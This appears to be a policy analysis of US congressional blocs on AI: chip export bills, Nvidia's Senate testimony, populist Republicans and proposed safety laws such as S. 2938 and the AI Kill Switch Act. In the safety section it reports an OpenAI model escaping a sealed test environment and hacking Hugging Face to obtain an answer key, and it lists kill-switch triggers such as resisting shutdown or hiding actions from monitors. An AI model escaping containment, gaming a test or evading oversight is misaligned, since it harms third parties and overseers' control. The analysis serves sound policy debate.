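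By mid-July all three bills were set to be added to the Senate's NDAA for fiscal year 2027, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Roger Wicker of Mississippi, who chairs Senate Armed Services, agreed to put them in a manager's amendment, a large package of changes agreed by the bill's leaders. But Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill that same week because of Trump's war in Iran. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, with nearly all Democrats opposed for the same reason, according to Lee (2026) in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*.

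So the Democrats who wanted the chip measures were holding up the bill that would carry them. Their votes suggest that chips mattered less to most Democrats than the war did, not that they opposed export controls.

The delay gave industry time to organise. In a letter of 3 September, groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, urged congressional leaders to leave Cotton's bill out. They wrote that even the impression of growing government control over American technology would do harm, because it would lead foreign customers to distrust American products. Anthropic was a notable exception to the industry's lobbying. Later that month Nvidia and AMD were also pressing the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

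The industry's worry about trust is reasonable, because a hospital in Brazil or a bank in India might well hesitate to buy a chip that sends its location to Washington. But on 30 November Nvidia said it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out computing power, to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. If Nvidia expects its customers to accept that, a legal requirement to track chips is unlikely to drive many of them away.

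In November many more Republicans signalled support for tighter controls, amid growing anger at Nvidia on Capitol Hill (Talking Points Memo, *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*). Some of these late supporters may lose interest when the scandal fades, but Cotton, Banks and Ricketts were sponsoring the bills well before it began.

Scott was the last holdout, and the negotiators needed his approval because his committee has jurisdiction over export controls. On 3 December he agreed to let all three bills into the defence package, as House and Senate leaders already had. Politico reported that this was the first time he had signalled support for the bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The final text had not appeared by 4 December, though Bloomberg had reported that it might within days.

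The bills could still fail. The defence bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so at least seven Democrats have to support it, and Democrats blocked it in July. Trump also said earlier in the year that he would sign nothing else until Congress sent him the SAVE America Act, a bill to tighten identification rules for voters. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects him to sign the defence bill anyway because he wants more military spending and money for the war, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65 percent. That seems a little low now that Scott has agreed, although Trump has vetoed a defence bill before.

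If the three bills fail, Nvidia might not benefit for long. They would expire when this Congress ends in early January, but Warren, who supports all of them, is due to take over the Banking Committee.

### Nvidia's chief executive before the Senate

On the day Scott gave his approval, his committee questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them.

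Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia's chips. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, asked why Nvidia had stopped supplying it in June 2025. Huang answered that Nvidia had inspected Megaspeed's data centres and that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes", according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Warren accused Huang of lying earlier when he said Nvidia had no evidence of diversion. He denied lying and said he still believed Megaspeed had not sent chips to China.

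Huang may be telling the truth about what he believed, but his answer shows the weakness of leaving enforcement to the seller. Nvidia was suspicious enough to give up a customer but never established what was in the boxes, and a company that profits from each sale has little reason to find out. Scott asked whether the country could trust such companies with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", an unusual question from a Republican chairman.

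Warren also challenged what Nvidia had told the government in its licence applications about the risk of Chinese military use. Huang said the company had argued that China's military was unlikely to depend on American technology. That is plausible, since no army wants to rely on a rival's supplier, but China's military could still make good use of the chips without depending on them.

The Republicans were at least as hostile as the Democrats. Banks accused Huang of dismissing national security warnings (PBS News, *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'*, 2026). Ricketts called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Trump has publicly supported Huang, so these Republicans were willing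 to embarrass the president over chips, which few of them have done over AI safety.

### Could chip tracking help to verify an agreement?

Countries that agreed to limit AI would need ways to check each other's compliance. If the agreement limited how much computing power a developer could use, inspectors would want to know how many advanced chips each country had and where they were. The Chip Security Act would give the United States some of that information and push companies to develop chips that can prove their location and reveal tampering. Negotiators could then consider working technology instead of mostly proposals.

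But the Act would leave large gaps. It covers American chips in foreign countries, but an agreement with China would depend mainly on chips inside China. Many of those are Chinese designs that no American law can reach, and others are smuggled chips that left the factory before any tracking rule existed. China would also want to check American data centres, which the bill would not help it do.

Beijing would have to trust the equipment as well. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained back doors, after American lawmakers had proposed a way to track chips. A tracker that reports only to Washington looks to Beijing like a spying device. For a treaty, both governments would need to be able to take the system apart and check that it revealed exactly what they had agreed to reveal.

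Inspectors would also need to know more than a chip's location. To learn what the chip is doing, they would need access to records of its computing or hardware that measures that computing, and none of the three bills requires either.

I expect chip tracking to be most useful in third countries. If China accepted a limit on large training runs, one of the easier ways to cheat would be to rent computing power in Southeast Asia through a front company. Location checks there and the AI OVERWATCH Act's rules on remote access would make this harder to hide.

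The smuggling cases show that buyers can hide large numbers of chips from a supplier that is at least nominally looking for them. Any inspector in China would face a larger version of the problem posed by Megaspeed's closed boxes, and an agreement would have to settle in advance what happens when a site refuses access. Hawks can also cite the cases as evidence that China would cheat, but Beijing never agreed to American export controls, so a Chinese company that evades them has not broken a promise made by its government.

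### Would the controls take away a bargaining chip?

Access to advanced chips is one of the more valuable things the United States could offer China in return for limits on AI. The AI OVERWATCH Act's 18-month ban on exporting the best chips would stop a president from offering them unless Congress agreed to lift it early. If the ban begins when Trump signs the defence bill this winter, it will last until about the middle of 2028.

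Warren thinks Congress should have that control. She said in September that legislation should set export policy, rather than talks between the administration and China, especially if technology executives take part. Trump's record gives her some reason to worry. He reversed the H20 halt within three months, and if a president trades chips for soybean purchases or tariff cuts, he cannot trade them again for AI safety.

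A statute might strengthen an American negotiator, who could tell Beijing that Congress will lift the ban only in return for serious limits and inspections. China would also have more reason to trust a concession that Congress had written into law, because the next president could not withdraw it alone. But a statute would make negotiations slower and less flexible. A negotiator who needs to offer a small concession to close a deal cannot wait months for both chambers to vote.

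Chips are an awkward concession to offer China in exchange for limits on AI. If an agreement is meant to restrict how much computing power anyone devotes to frontier models, sending China another million processors makes it harder to verify and more dangerous if it collapses. Tariff relief would not cause these problems. Permission to service older chipmaking machines would cause them to a lesser extent, and the executive branch could still grant it under the December terms of the MATCH Act.

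China's reaction is harder to predict. Liu Chang, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, said in July that the United States should "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies", Chow reported. A government that already sees chip controls as an attempt to hold it back may see a proposed limit on AI development the same way. But a country short of chips has less to lose from a limit on computing power, and might prefer one that also binds the United States.

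### What agreement would the hawks accept?

The hawks have said much more about what China should not have than about what it could agree to. Schumer told Trump to "draw a hard line" with Xi, which could mean demanding safety limits or refusing to discuss them. The bills contain detailed rules for exporters and allies but no negotiating position, so support for them is poor evidence of whether a member would support or oppose an agreement.

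Warren looks the easiest of them to persuade, since she wants to restrain AI development at home and would lose nothing she values if China did the same. Scott looks much harder to persuade, because he has said that sitting out the race is not an option, which rules out a one-sided pause and probably a mutual one too. Josh Hawley of Missouri, who has proposed cutting AI ties with China altogether, would presumably object to any agreement that required close technical cooperation.

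The other members' support may depend largely on whether the agreement leaves export controls alone. If it does, hawks can support it without giving up the advantage that the chip bills are meant to protect. The controls would also partly address Johnson's objection to slowing down, because China would find it harder to overtake the United States with fewer chips if it broke the agreement. If the agreement relaxes the controls, members such as Banks would have to vote to undo their own legislation, and they would want far better inspections than Nvidia's at Megaspeed.

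## Conservatives who distrust the AI companies

Conservative populists distrust China about as much as the hawks do, but they also distrust the American companies that are trying to beat it. The best known in Congress have been senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and, in the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia. The populists want states to be free to act until federal law restrains the AI companies.

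### The case against the companies

The populists' basic complaint is that AI companies keep the profits from their products while other people bear the harm. A chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking makes money for its owner even if it encourages the teenager to self-harm. A company can train a music generator on a singer's recordings and then sell songs that compete with hers, without paying her.

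Blackburn says she wants to protect four groups: children, creators, conservatives and communities (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Hawley has sponsored narrower bills on several of the same subjects, usually with Democrats. He and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced the GUARD Act, on children's use of chatbots, and he and Mark Warner of Virginia introduced a bill that would require companies to report layoffs caused by AI.

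The populists' strongest argument is about children. A grieving family may have to persuade a court that a chatbot counts as a product before their case can proceed. A clear statute would remove that obstacle, although Cruz says existing law already covers most harms from AI. The populists' proposal for dealing with job losses is much weaker than their complaint about them. Congress would learn from quarterly reports to the Labor Department how many jobs AI had eliminated, but the reports would not prevent those losses.

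Political bias is the hardest of these complaints to turn into law. Blackburn believes AI systems discriminate against conservatives, and she wants outside auditors to check high-risk systems for political bias every year. But someone would have to decide what counts as a politically neutral answer, and conservatives might not like the standard a Democratic administration chose.

### Should states be free to act?

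Blackburn called the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws "AI amnesty" because it offered no federal rules to replace the state laws it would have suspended. She helped lead the opposition before the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Greene voted for the House bill that contained the moratorium, then said she had not known it was there and would have voted no if she had. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also asked congressional leaders to drop it.

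Some Republican states have since gone further than Congress. In September 2026 Florida, which Trump won easily, sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The populists disagree about whether a federal AI law should override state laws. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) reports that Blackburn objects to limiting state rules without a federal law, and she has offered to override some state laws in return for federal protections. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican in the House, called federal preemption a "non-starter" in June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. So a member who voted against the moratorium might still accept a trade or might reject any preemption on principle.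 This matters for an international agreement because the federal government could hardly promise China a national limit on AI and let each state decide whether to apply it.

### Blackburn's federal proposal

Blackburn calls her proposal the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. She published a summary in December 2025 and a 291-page draft in March 2026, after working on it with the White House, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026).

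The draft would give chatbot developers a duty of care, meaning they would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users. It would let families, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective AI systems. It would also repeal Section 230, which protects online platforms from lawsuits, so its effects would reach well beyond AI.

The December summary from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, sets out two areas in which federal law would displace state law. The table also includes terms of the March draft, as described in Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026).

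| Subject of the state law | What Blackburn proposed |
|---|---|
| How frontier developers manage catastrophic risk | Federal law replaces state law (December version) |
| AI copies of a person's voice or likeness | Federal law replaces most state law (December version) |
| Children's safety online | Federal law overrides conflicting state laws, but states can protect children more strongly |
| General law, such as negligence or fraud | State law stays in force |

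The clause in the first row matters most for frontier models. It would have replaced state rules with requirements that large developers write plans for managing catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. California had imposed broadly similar duties a few months earlier, so its law would probably have been the main one replaced. Blackburn did not mention this clause in her March announcement, and she may have dropped it.

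Even the December version left states more power than the White House wanted. In the framework it released two days after Blackburn's draft, the administration asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and opposed creating any new federal regulator.

Blackburn and the White House disagree about copyright too. The administration believes that companies may lawfully train models on copyrighted work, and it wants the courts to settle the question. Blackburn's draft would instead declare that unauthorised training is not "fair use", the main copyright exception the companies rely on.

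The law firm Manatt, in *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, gave the bill little chance of advancing in its current form but expected many of its provisions to reappear in narrower bills. Several of those provisions are already in separate bills with Democratic sponsors, which should help them survive after Blackburn leaves the Senate.

### Who will be left in January 2027

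Hawley is the only populist named here who will still be in Congress once Blackburn leaves. Missouri re-elected him in 2024, and his term runs until January 2031. Greene resigned from the House in January 2026 after falling out with Trump, and Roy gave up his seat to run for Texas attorney general.

Blackburn won the election for governor of Tennessee in November. She is likely to resign from the Senate just before her inauguration on 16 January, according to Motycka's *The Quiet Race to Be Blackburn's Senate Replacement*. Depending on the timing, either she or the outgoing governor, Bill Lee, will appoint a successor to serve until the November 2028 election (Skinner, *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*, 2026). John Geer, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, told Skinner that Blackburn would probably look for someone with similar views. But a similarly conservative successor might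 not share her interest in AI, which is unusual among Republican senators.

She could still have some influence as governor. If Congress tries again to override state AI laws, she and other governors will decide whether to fight it.

### Republicans who would bind American companies

Any agreement that limits AI development has to lead to rules that American companies obey, and in the next Congress those rules will need some Republican votes. Deregulatory Republicans object to such rules, and the hawks' chip bills mainly restrict what companies sell abroad. Among Republicans, populists have most clearly proposed restricting what American AI companies do at home.

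Blackburn's copyright proposal is the best evidence of this. It would require American developers to get permission to train on American songs and books, while Chinese developers could keep training on them without it. Cruz would consider this disadvantage to American companies a strong reason to reject the rule. Blackburn proposed it anyway, which suggests she does not think the race with China outweighs every other concern.

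Hawley and Blackburn have also backed federal testing of advanced AI. Hawley's bill with Blumenthal would have the Energy Department assess risks such as loss of control, and he and Blumenthal have pressed congressional leaders for a vote, Solender reported. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". The proposal Blackburn summarised in December would have prohibited developers from deploying an advanced system until they complied with a similar programme. An international agreement to limit AI systems would need similar testing, because each government would need the power to examine the systems it promised to limit.

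But these measures fall far short of a cap on how capable AI can become. Liability and copyright rules make development more expensive, but companies can continue if they pay. Blackburn still says she wants the United States to win "the global race for AI supremacy", so she could support every restraint in her own bill and still vote against a treaty that ended the race.

The group is also a minority in its own party. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026, according to Lau and colleagues.

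### Hawley's bill to cut AI ties with China

In January 2025 Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a cheap and capable model, and American technology shares had fallen sharply. Hawley argued that every dollar and piece of data that went into Chinese AI would "ultimately be used against the United States", according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025).

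The bill has four main parts:

- **Trade.** After 180 days, nobody could import AI technology or intellectual property from China or export it there. Wilful violators would face the criminal penalties for breaking export controls, which run to 20 years in prison.
- **Research.** Americans could not do AI research in China, or anywhere in collaboration with a Chinese university, laboratory, company or government body.
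- **Information.** Americans could not send information about AI research directly to China, or receive it from there.
- **Investment.** After a year, Americans could not own part of a Chinese AI company, or lend to it, if it helped the military, built surveillance tools or had a role in human rights abuses.

An organisation that broke the research or information rules could be fined up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million. Violators would also lose their federal contracts and grants and be barred from new federal grants or loans for five years. The government could sue for three times the damage it suffered. A permanent resident might face deportation, because the bill would make the offence an aggravated felony under immigration law.

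The bill's terms cover much harmless activity. Its definition of AI includes almost any software that helps someone make a decision. Read literally, the bill would let the government fine an American for emailing a paper on AI safety to a colleague in Shanghai. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that the bill could stifle American innovation and damage the technical lead it was meant to protect. The import ban, for instance, would stop American researchers from downloading DeepSeek's models, even to look for weaknesses in them.

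The bill would also make an AI agreement with China harder to carry out, because it makes no exception for safety research. An American company that discovered a dangerous flaw common to many models could not share its research with a Chinese developer. American scientists could not work with a Chinese ministry on a method of inspecting data centres, because the bill lists the Chinese government as a forbidden partner. Congress could add an exception when it approved an agreement, but Hawley would have to agree to a kind of cooperation he once proposed to punish.

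Some agreements would conflict with the bill much less. For example, two countries can each promise not to train models above a certain size, which doesn't require them to share any research. Inspectors would still have to exchange some technical information, but far less than a joint research programme would require.

The bill is also nearly two years old. Hawley introduced it when one Chinese company was causing alarm, eight months before his evaluation bill with Blumenthal. It is good evidence that he opposes helping China build AI, but weaker evidence of how he would respond to a proposal that both countries build less of it.

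### Sovereignty and global bodies

Populists also tend to distrust international organisations. In February 2025 Roy introduced the DEFUND Act, which would withdraw the United States from the United Nations, and Blackburn cosponsored the Senate version. Members who want to leave the UN would presumably reject a UN agency with power over American data centres.

A deal between Washington and Beijing would not need such an agency, and Blackburn has accepted some international work on AI. Her March draft would create "international alliances on AI standards, research, and development", according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She probably has friendly countries in mind, but the provision suggests that she objects to particular partners and institutions rather than to all cooperation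 on AI.

### Bannon and Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly

Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts the programme *War Room*, is the populists' most prominent ally outside Congress. He endorsed Blackburn's proposal in December 2025 as a way to stop "tech bros" from getting rich by exploiting Americans. In March 2026 he joined progressives, labour unions and faith groups in backing a declaration of principles on AI, Dawn reported. The principles include keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentrations of power.

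On 15 September 2026, Bannon and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, organised the event to persuade Congress to act faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026).

Sanders and Bannon both criticized the AI companies. Sanders told AI executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who want serious guardrails, and Bannon said that Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". They disagreed about China, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party, denying China chips and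 access to American technology, before turning to regulation at home.

The speakers had no common plan even on domestic law. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, promoted her joint bill with Jay Obernolte. It would require safety disclosures from frontier developers but preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Some safety advocates dislike the bill because of the preemption.

The assembly is therefore better evidence of a shared opponent than of a shared policy. The bills that Hawley and Blackburn have written with Democrats do show some shared policy, because they commit both sides to the same text, but none of them deals with a pause in AI development or a treaty with China.

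Bannon's position may be closer to Sanders's than it sounded. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely. An American ban would not stop China from building it, and cutting off chips would only slow China down. Someone who wants nobody to build it therefore has a reason to want China bound by a ban too, even if he would rather not negotiate with its government.

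But Bannon has no vote in Congress, and none of the populists who have served there appears to have publicly endorsed or rejected an AI accord with China. A remark in an interview or on a podcast could easily have gone unnoticed. Hawley's position will matter most after January. He would probably be easier to persuade if the agreement left chip controls in place, required little joint research and put its heaviest duties on the large AI companies.

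## Members of both parties who want protection against catastrophic AI risks

Hawley is also one of the safety-minded members and works mainly with Blumenthal. The most active pair in the House are Ted Lieu of California, a member of the Democratic leadership, and Nathaniel Moran of Texas, a conservative Republican on the select committee on China. Their bills would give the government ways to find out what a frontier model can do and to stop one that goes wrong.

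### The case for outside checks

These members fear that a criminal or a hostile state could use a frontier model to attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. They also fear that a model could cause great damage that nobody intended by pursuing a goal its developer gave it.

Lieu's main example is the OpenAI incident of July 2026, which he describes in *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026). OpenAI gave its most advanced model a cybersecurity test in a sealed environment with no internet access. The model broke out, took tens of thousands of actions and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get the answer key. "It was just trying to finish its homework," Lieu wrote, and he finds that more frightening than malice. He says an AI agent lacks the common sense of his son, who comes home without milk if he is given too little money for it.

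OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off during the test, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), so the incident is weak evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary use. It is stronger evidence about containment, because one of the world's richest AI companies built a sealed environment that failed to contain its own model.

Safety-minded members also argue that companies cannot be the only judges of their own products. A company that gets an alarming but ambiguous test result a week before a launch has a strong financial reason to interpret it favorably. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, makes a similar point about research, saying that almost nobody is working on how to stop AI from forming its own objectives because the work does not pay. His bill would fund that work through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (Office of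 Rep. Sherman, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*). Sherman understates what the companies do, since Anthropic and OpenAI both employ researchers on this problem, but the companies decide how much to spend on it and what to publish.

Moran worries most about AI that does AI research. In his October 2025 article *Open the pod bay doors, Congress*, he argued that models were starting to help build their own successors and might soon improve faster than anyone could understand or regulate them.

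### From licences to tests

The first bipartisan plans would have required more than the current bills do. In September 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal published a short framework for a federal AI law. An independent oversight body would have licensed companies that built advanced general-purpose models, on condition that they tested the models before release and reported serious incidents. The framework would also have let people harmed by AI sue the companies.

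In April 2024 Republican Mitt Romney of Utah proposed a narrower plan with Republican Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King. It covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear attacks. Developers of the largest models would have had to notify the government before training them and get a licence before releasing them. That December the four senators and Democrat Maggie Hassan turned the plan into a bill, which would have set up a safety review office in the Commerce Department. They called it the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, already presenting safety as a way to stay ahead of China. The bill died when that Congress ended two weeks later, and Romney retired.

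Since then the sponsors have mostly dropped licensing, probably because Trump returned to office opposed to new AI rules and any bill now needs Republican votes.

### What S. 2938 would require

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would require developers of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. They would also have to hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request.

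The department would offer classified tests of each system, including attempts to bypass its safeguards. Testers would look for signs that the system might escape control, deceive its operators or help a foreign adversary build weapons. A developer that refused to cooperate could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The bill does not require models to pass the tests, though. A developer complies by taking part and handing over what the department asks for. A developer whose model failed every test would receive a report on the risks and could lawfully release the model the next day.

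The bill's ban on release also applies only when a developer makes a system available to others, so it would not have covered OpenAI's internal test in July. The duty to take part starts earlier, when a developer takes steps to begin training, so the department might at least have been examining OpenAI's model before it broke out.

Congress would decide whether to adopt stronger rules. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, covering licensing and the monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. It would also have to develop options, including nationalisation, for preventing or managing superintelligence. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

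Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, argues that the duty to provide information is regulation in practice and would certainly lead to more. It also points out that the bill provides no new money. The lack of funding may be the bigger problem, because people who can test frontier models are scarce and expensive, and without them the department might have to rely on the companies' own tests.

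The Senate referred the bill to Cruz's Commerce Committee, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action since. Hawley and Blumenthal will have to reintroduce it in January, when Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to replace Cruz. Even if all 56 members of the new Democratic caucus supported it, Hawley would need three more Republicans to end a filibuster.

### How a government shutdown order would work

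Lieu and Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down.

The Homeland Security secretary could order a company to use these powers after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. This could mean that a model:

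- caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage that its developer or operator did not intend;
- interfered with an instruction to shut it down;
- hid its abilities or actions from a monitoring system; or
- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have to obey as soon as practicable and preserve the model's weights and records for investigators. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Five days of silence from the secretary would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

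Moran has a separate bill on reporting, set out in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran). The three bills divide the work among three departments:

| | S. 2938 | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department | Energy | Homeland Security | Commerce |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ calculations in training | More than $100 million of computing; company earns at least $500 million a year from them | Commerce decides, based on capability |
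| Main duty | Take part in testing and hand over materials | Be able to shut the model down | Report dangerous capabilities and incidents |
| Deadline for reports | None | 15 days | 7 days |

The thresholds in S. 2938 (10²⁶ calculations) and the Kill Switch Act ($100 million) are currently close. If a rented chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour, 10²⁶ calculations cost about $140 million. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million will buy more of it, so the Kill Switch Act would cover only larger and larger models unless Homeland Security lowered the figure. The department could do so in its annual review, but changing the threshold in S. 2938 would take a new act of Congress.

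Lieu's office says the Kill Switch Act addresses the problems behind two recent incidents (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), but it is doubtful that the text covers either. The first, the Hugging Face attack, began during a test, and the bill exempts "structured testing". The government could argue that the exemption ended when the model left its controlled environment, but OpenAI could dispute that in court.

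In the second incident, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used an export control order to force Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. Officials had decided that the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Lieu cites this as proof that Washington needs a better tool than trade law. But his bill would allow an order only after an incident, and its list of qualifying incidents does not include the discovery of a dangerous ability that nobody has yet misused.

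Any kill switch also has a physical limit. A company can turn off a model on its own servers, but not copies that other people have downloaded or that the model has hidden on someone else's computer.

### Who moved in September 2026

On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and gave up his shares. He said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, agreed and put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years (Reuters, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*, 2026). Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe (Smith, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, 2026). Other current and former staff at Anthropic and OpenAI gave similar warnings, and within days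 Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown.

Earlier warnings from AI company staff had drawn a narrower response in Congress, Rozen reported. This time dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action, according to Solender (2026) in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. They included senators Mark Kelly of Arizona and Chris Murphy of Connecticut, both possible presidential candidates. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.

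Cruz was a more surprising addition. He said on television that he was working with Thune and Klobuchar on a bill to deal with AI's "catastrophic risks". But Thune had been working on that bill since well before Coxon resigned, so it is unclear whether the warnings changed Cruz's mind. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said that the committee could not take up the bill until after the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

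Some Democrats were unmoved too. The senior Democrat on one committee, who may well become its chair in January, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The member liked the idea of a select committee on AI because it would save other committees' staff from studying the subject. Lieu has proposed such a committee to the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, who was undecided in September. Now that Democrats have won the House, they can set one up without Republican votes.

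Trump and Johnson chose voluntary promises, and on 29 September they met AI executives, who signed what Trump called a "morally binding" commitment to safety values. The next day, Andy Kim said that Congress could not rely on voluntary commitments, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

He was speaking at a hearing on AI hacking that Hawley chaired. Hawley used the hearing to promote another bill, which would make companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. The bill would also make clear that criminal hacking laws apply to both companies and users. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned the senators that prosecutors often have to prove intent, a test that lawmakers wrote with people in mind. He preferred strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its agent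 does even if the developer was careful.

Hawley got little help from other Republicans. Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed the need to keep up with China. But Ashley Moody, also a Florida Republican, asked about incident reporting, so she may be open to a bill like Moran's. Another Republican, John Kennedy of Louisiana, was planning his own kill switch bill (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

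Hawley, Blumenthal, Lieu and Moran had all sponsored or cosponsored safety bills before September, at a time when doing so brought them much less attention. Members who first spoke up that month may be just as sincere, but most have not yet committed to a specific bill.

### Objections to the safety bills

Trump asked in September why an industry's leaders would want regulation. A common answer is regulatory capture, in which companies make the rules meant to restrain them work in their favor. That worry has some basis here, since OpenAI is lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements and Moran's reporting bill would have the Commerce Department consult AI developers about which incidents they must report.

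But a new company would be exempt from the Kill Switch Act until it earned $500 million a year from its models, and few small companies can afford 10²⁶ calculations. A company that wanted a compliant regulator would also be unlikely to choose one that could demand its model weights and training data.

Other sceptics consider the harms speculative. That is a good reason to be wary of rules that would be expensive now, but a weaker objection to S. 2938, which would mostly serve to collect evidence. If the tests found nothing alarming, the sceptics' case would be stronger, although a model capable of deceiving its developers might also deceive the government's testers.

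Sponsors answer the objection that safety rules would help China by comparing the rules to a car's brakes. In the announcement by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall argued that cars can go fast because they have brakes. Beall runs the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports both of Moran's bills. The comparison works for sales, since a hospital is more likely to buy an AI agent that it knows someone can stop, but it works less well for a race to train the next model, where speed matters more than customers' trust.

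Sponsors of the Kill Switch Act could answer the China objection more simply, by saying that an off switch imposes little burden until someone uses it. The objection is harder to answer for S. 2938, because testing could delay a release and a second copy of a model's weights would give Chinese spies a second target. The Energy Department does, however, have long experience guarding secrets, including the country's nuclear weapons designs.

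A president could also abuse the Kill Switch Act to punish a company. Trump has attacked Amodei by name. An order would take effect before any judge had seen it, and the definition of lost control is broad enough to include a model that disobeys an instruction in a "high-stakes context". A court could later overturn a baseless order, but by then the company might have lost many of its customers.

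### What the sponsors say about other countries

Neither S. 2938 nor the Kill Switch Act calls for international talks. S. 2938 mentions foreign adversaries only as possible users of dangerous AI, and the Kill Switch Act mentions other countries only as places where Homeland Security might investigate. The 2023 Hawley–Blumenthal framework recommended export controls and sanctions to keep advanced AI from China and Russia. Some Democrats do want international negotiations, as Cantwell's letter to Trump shows.

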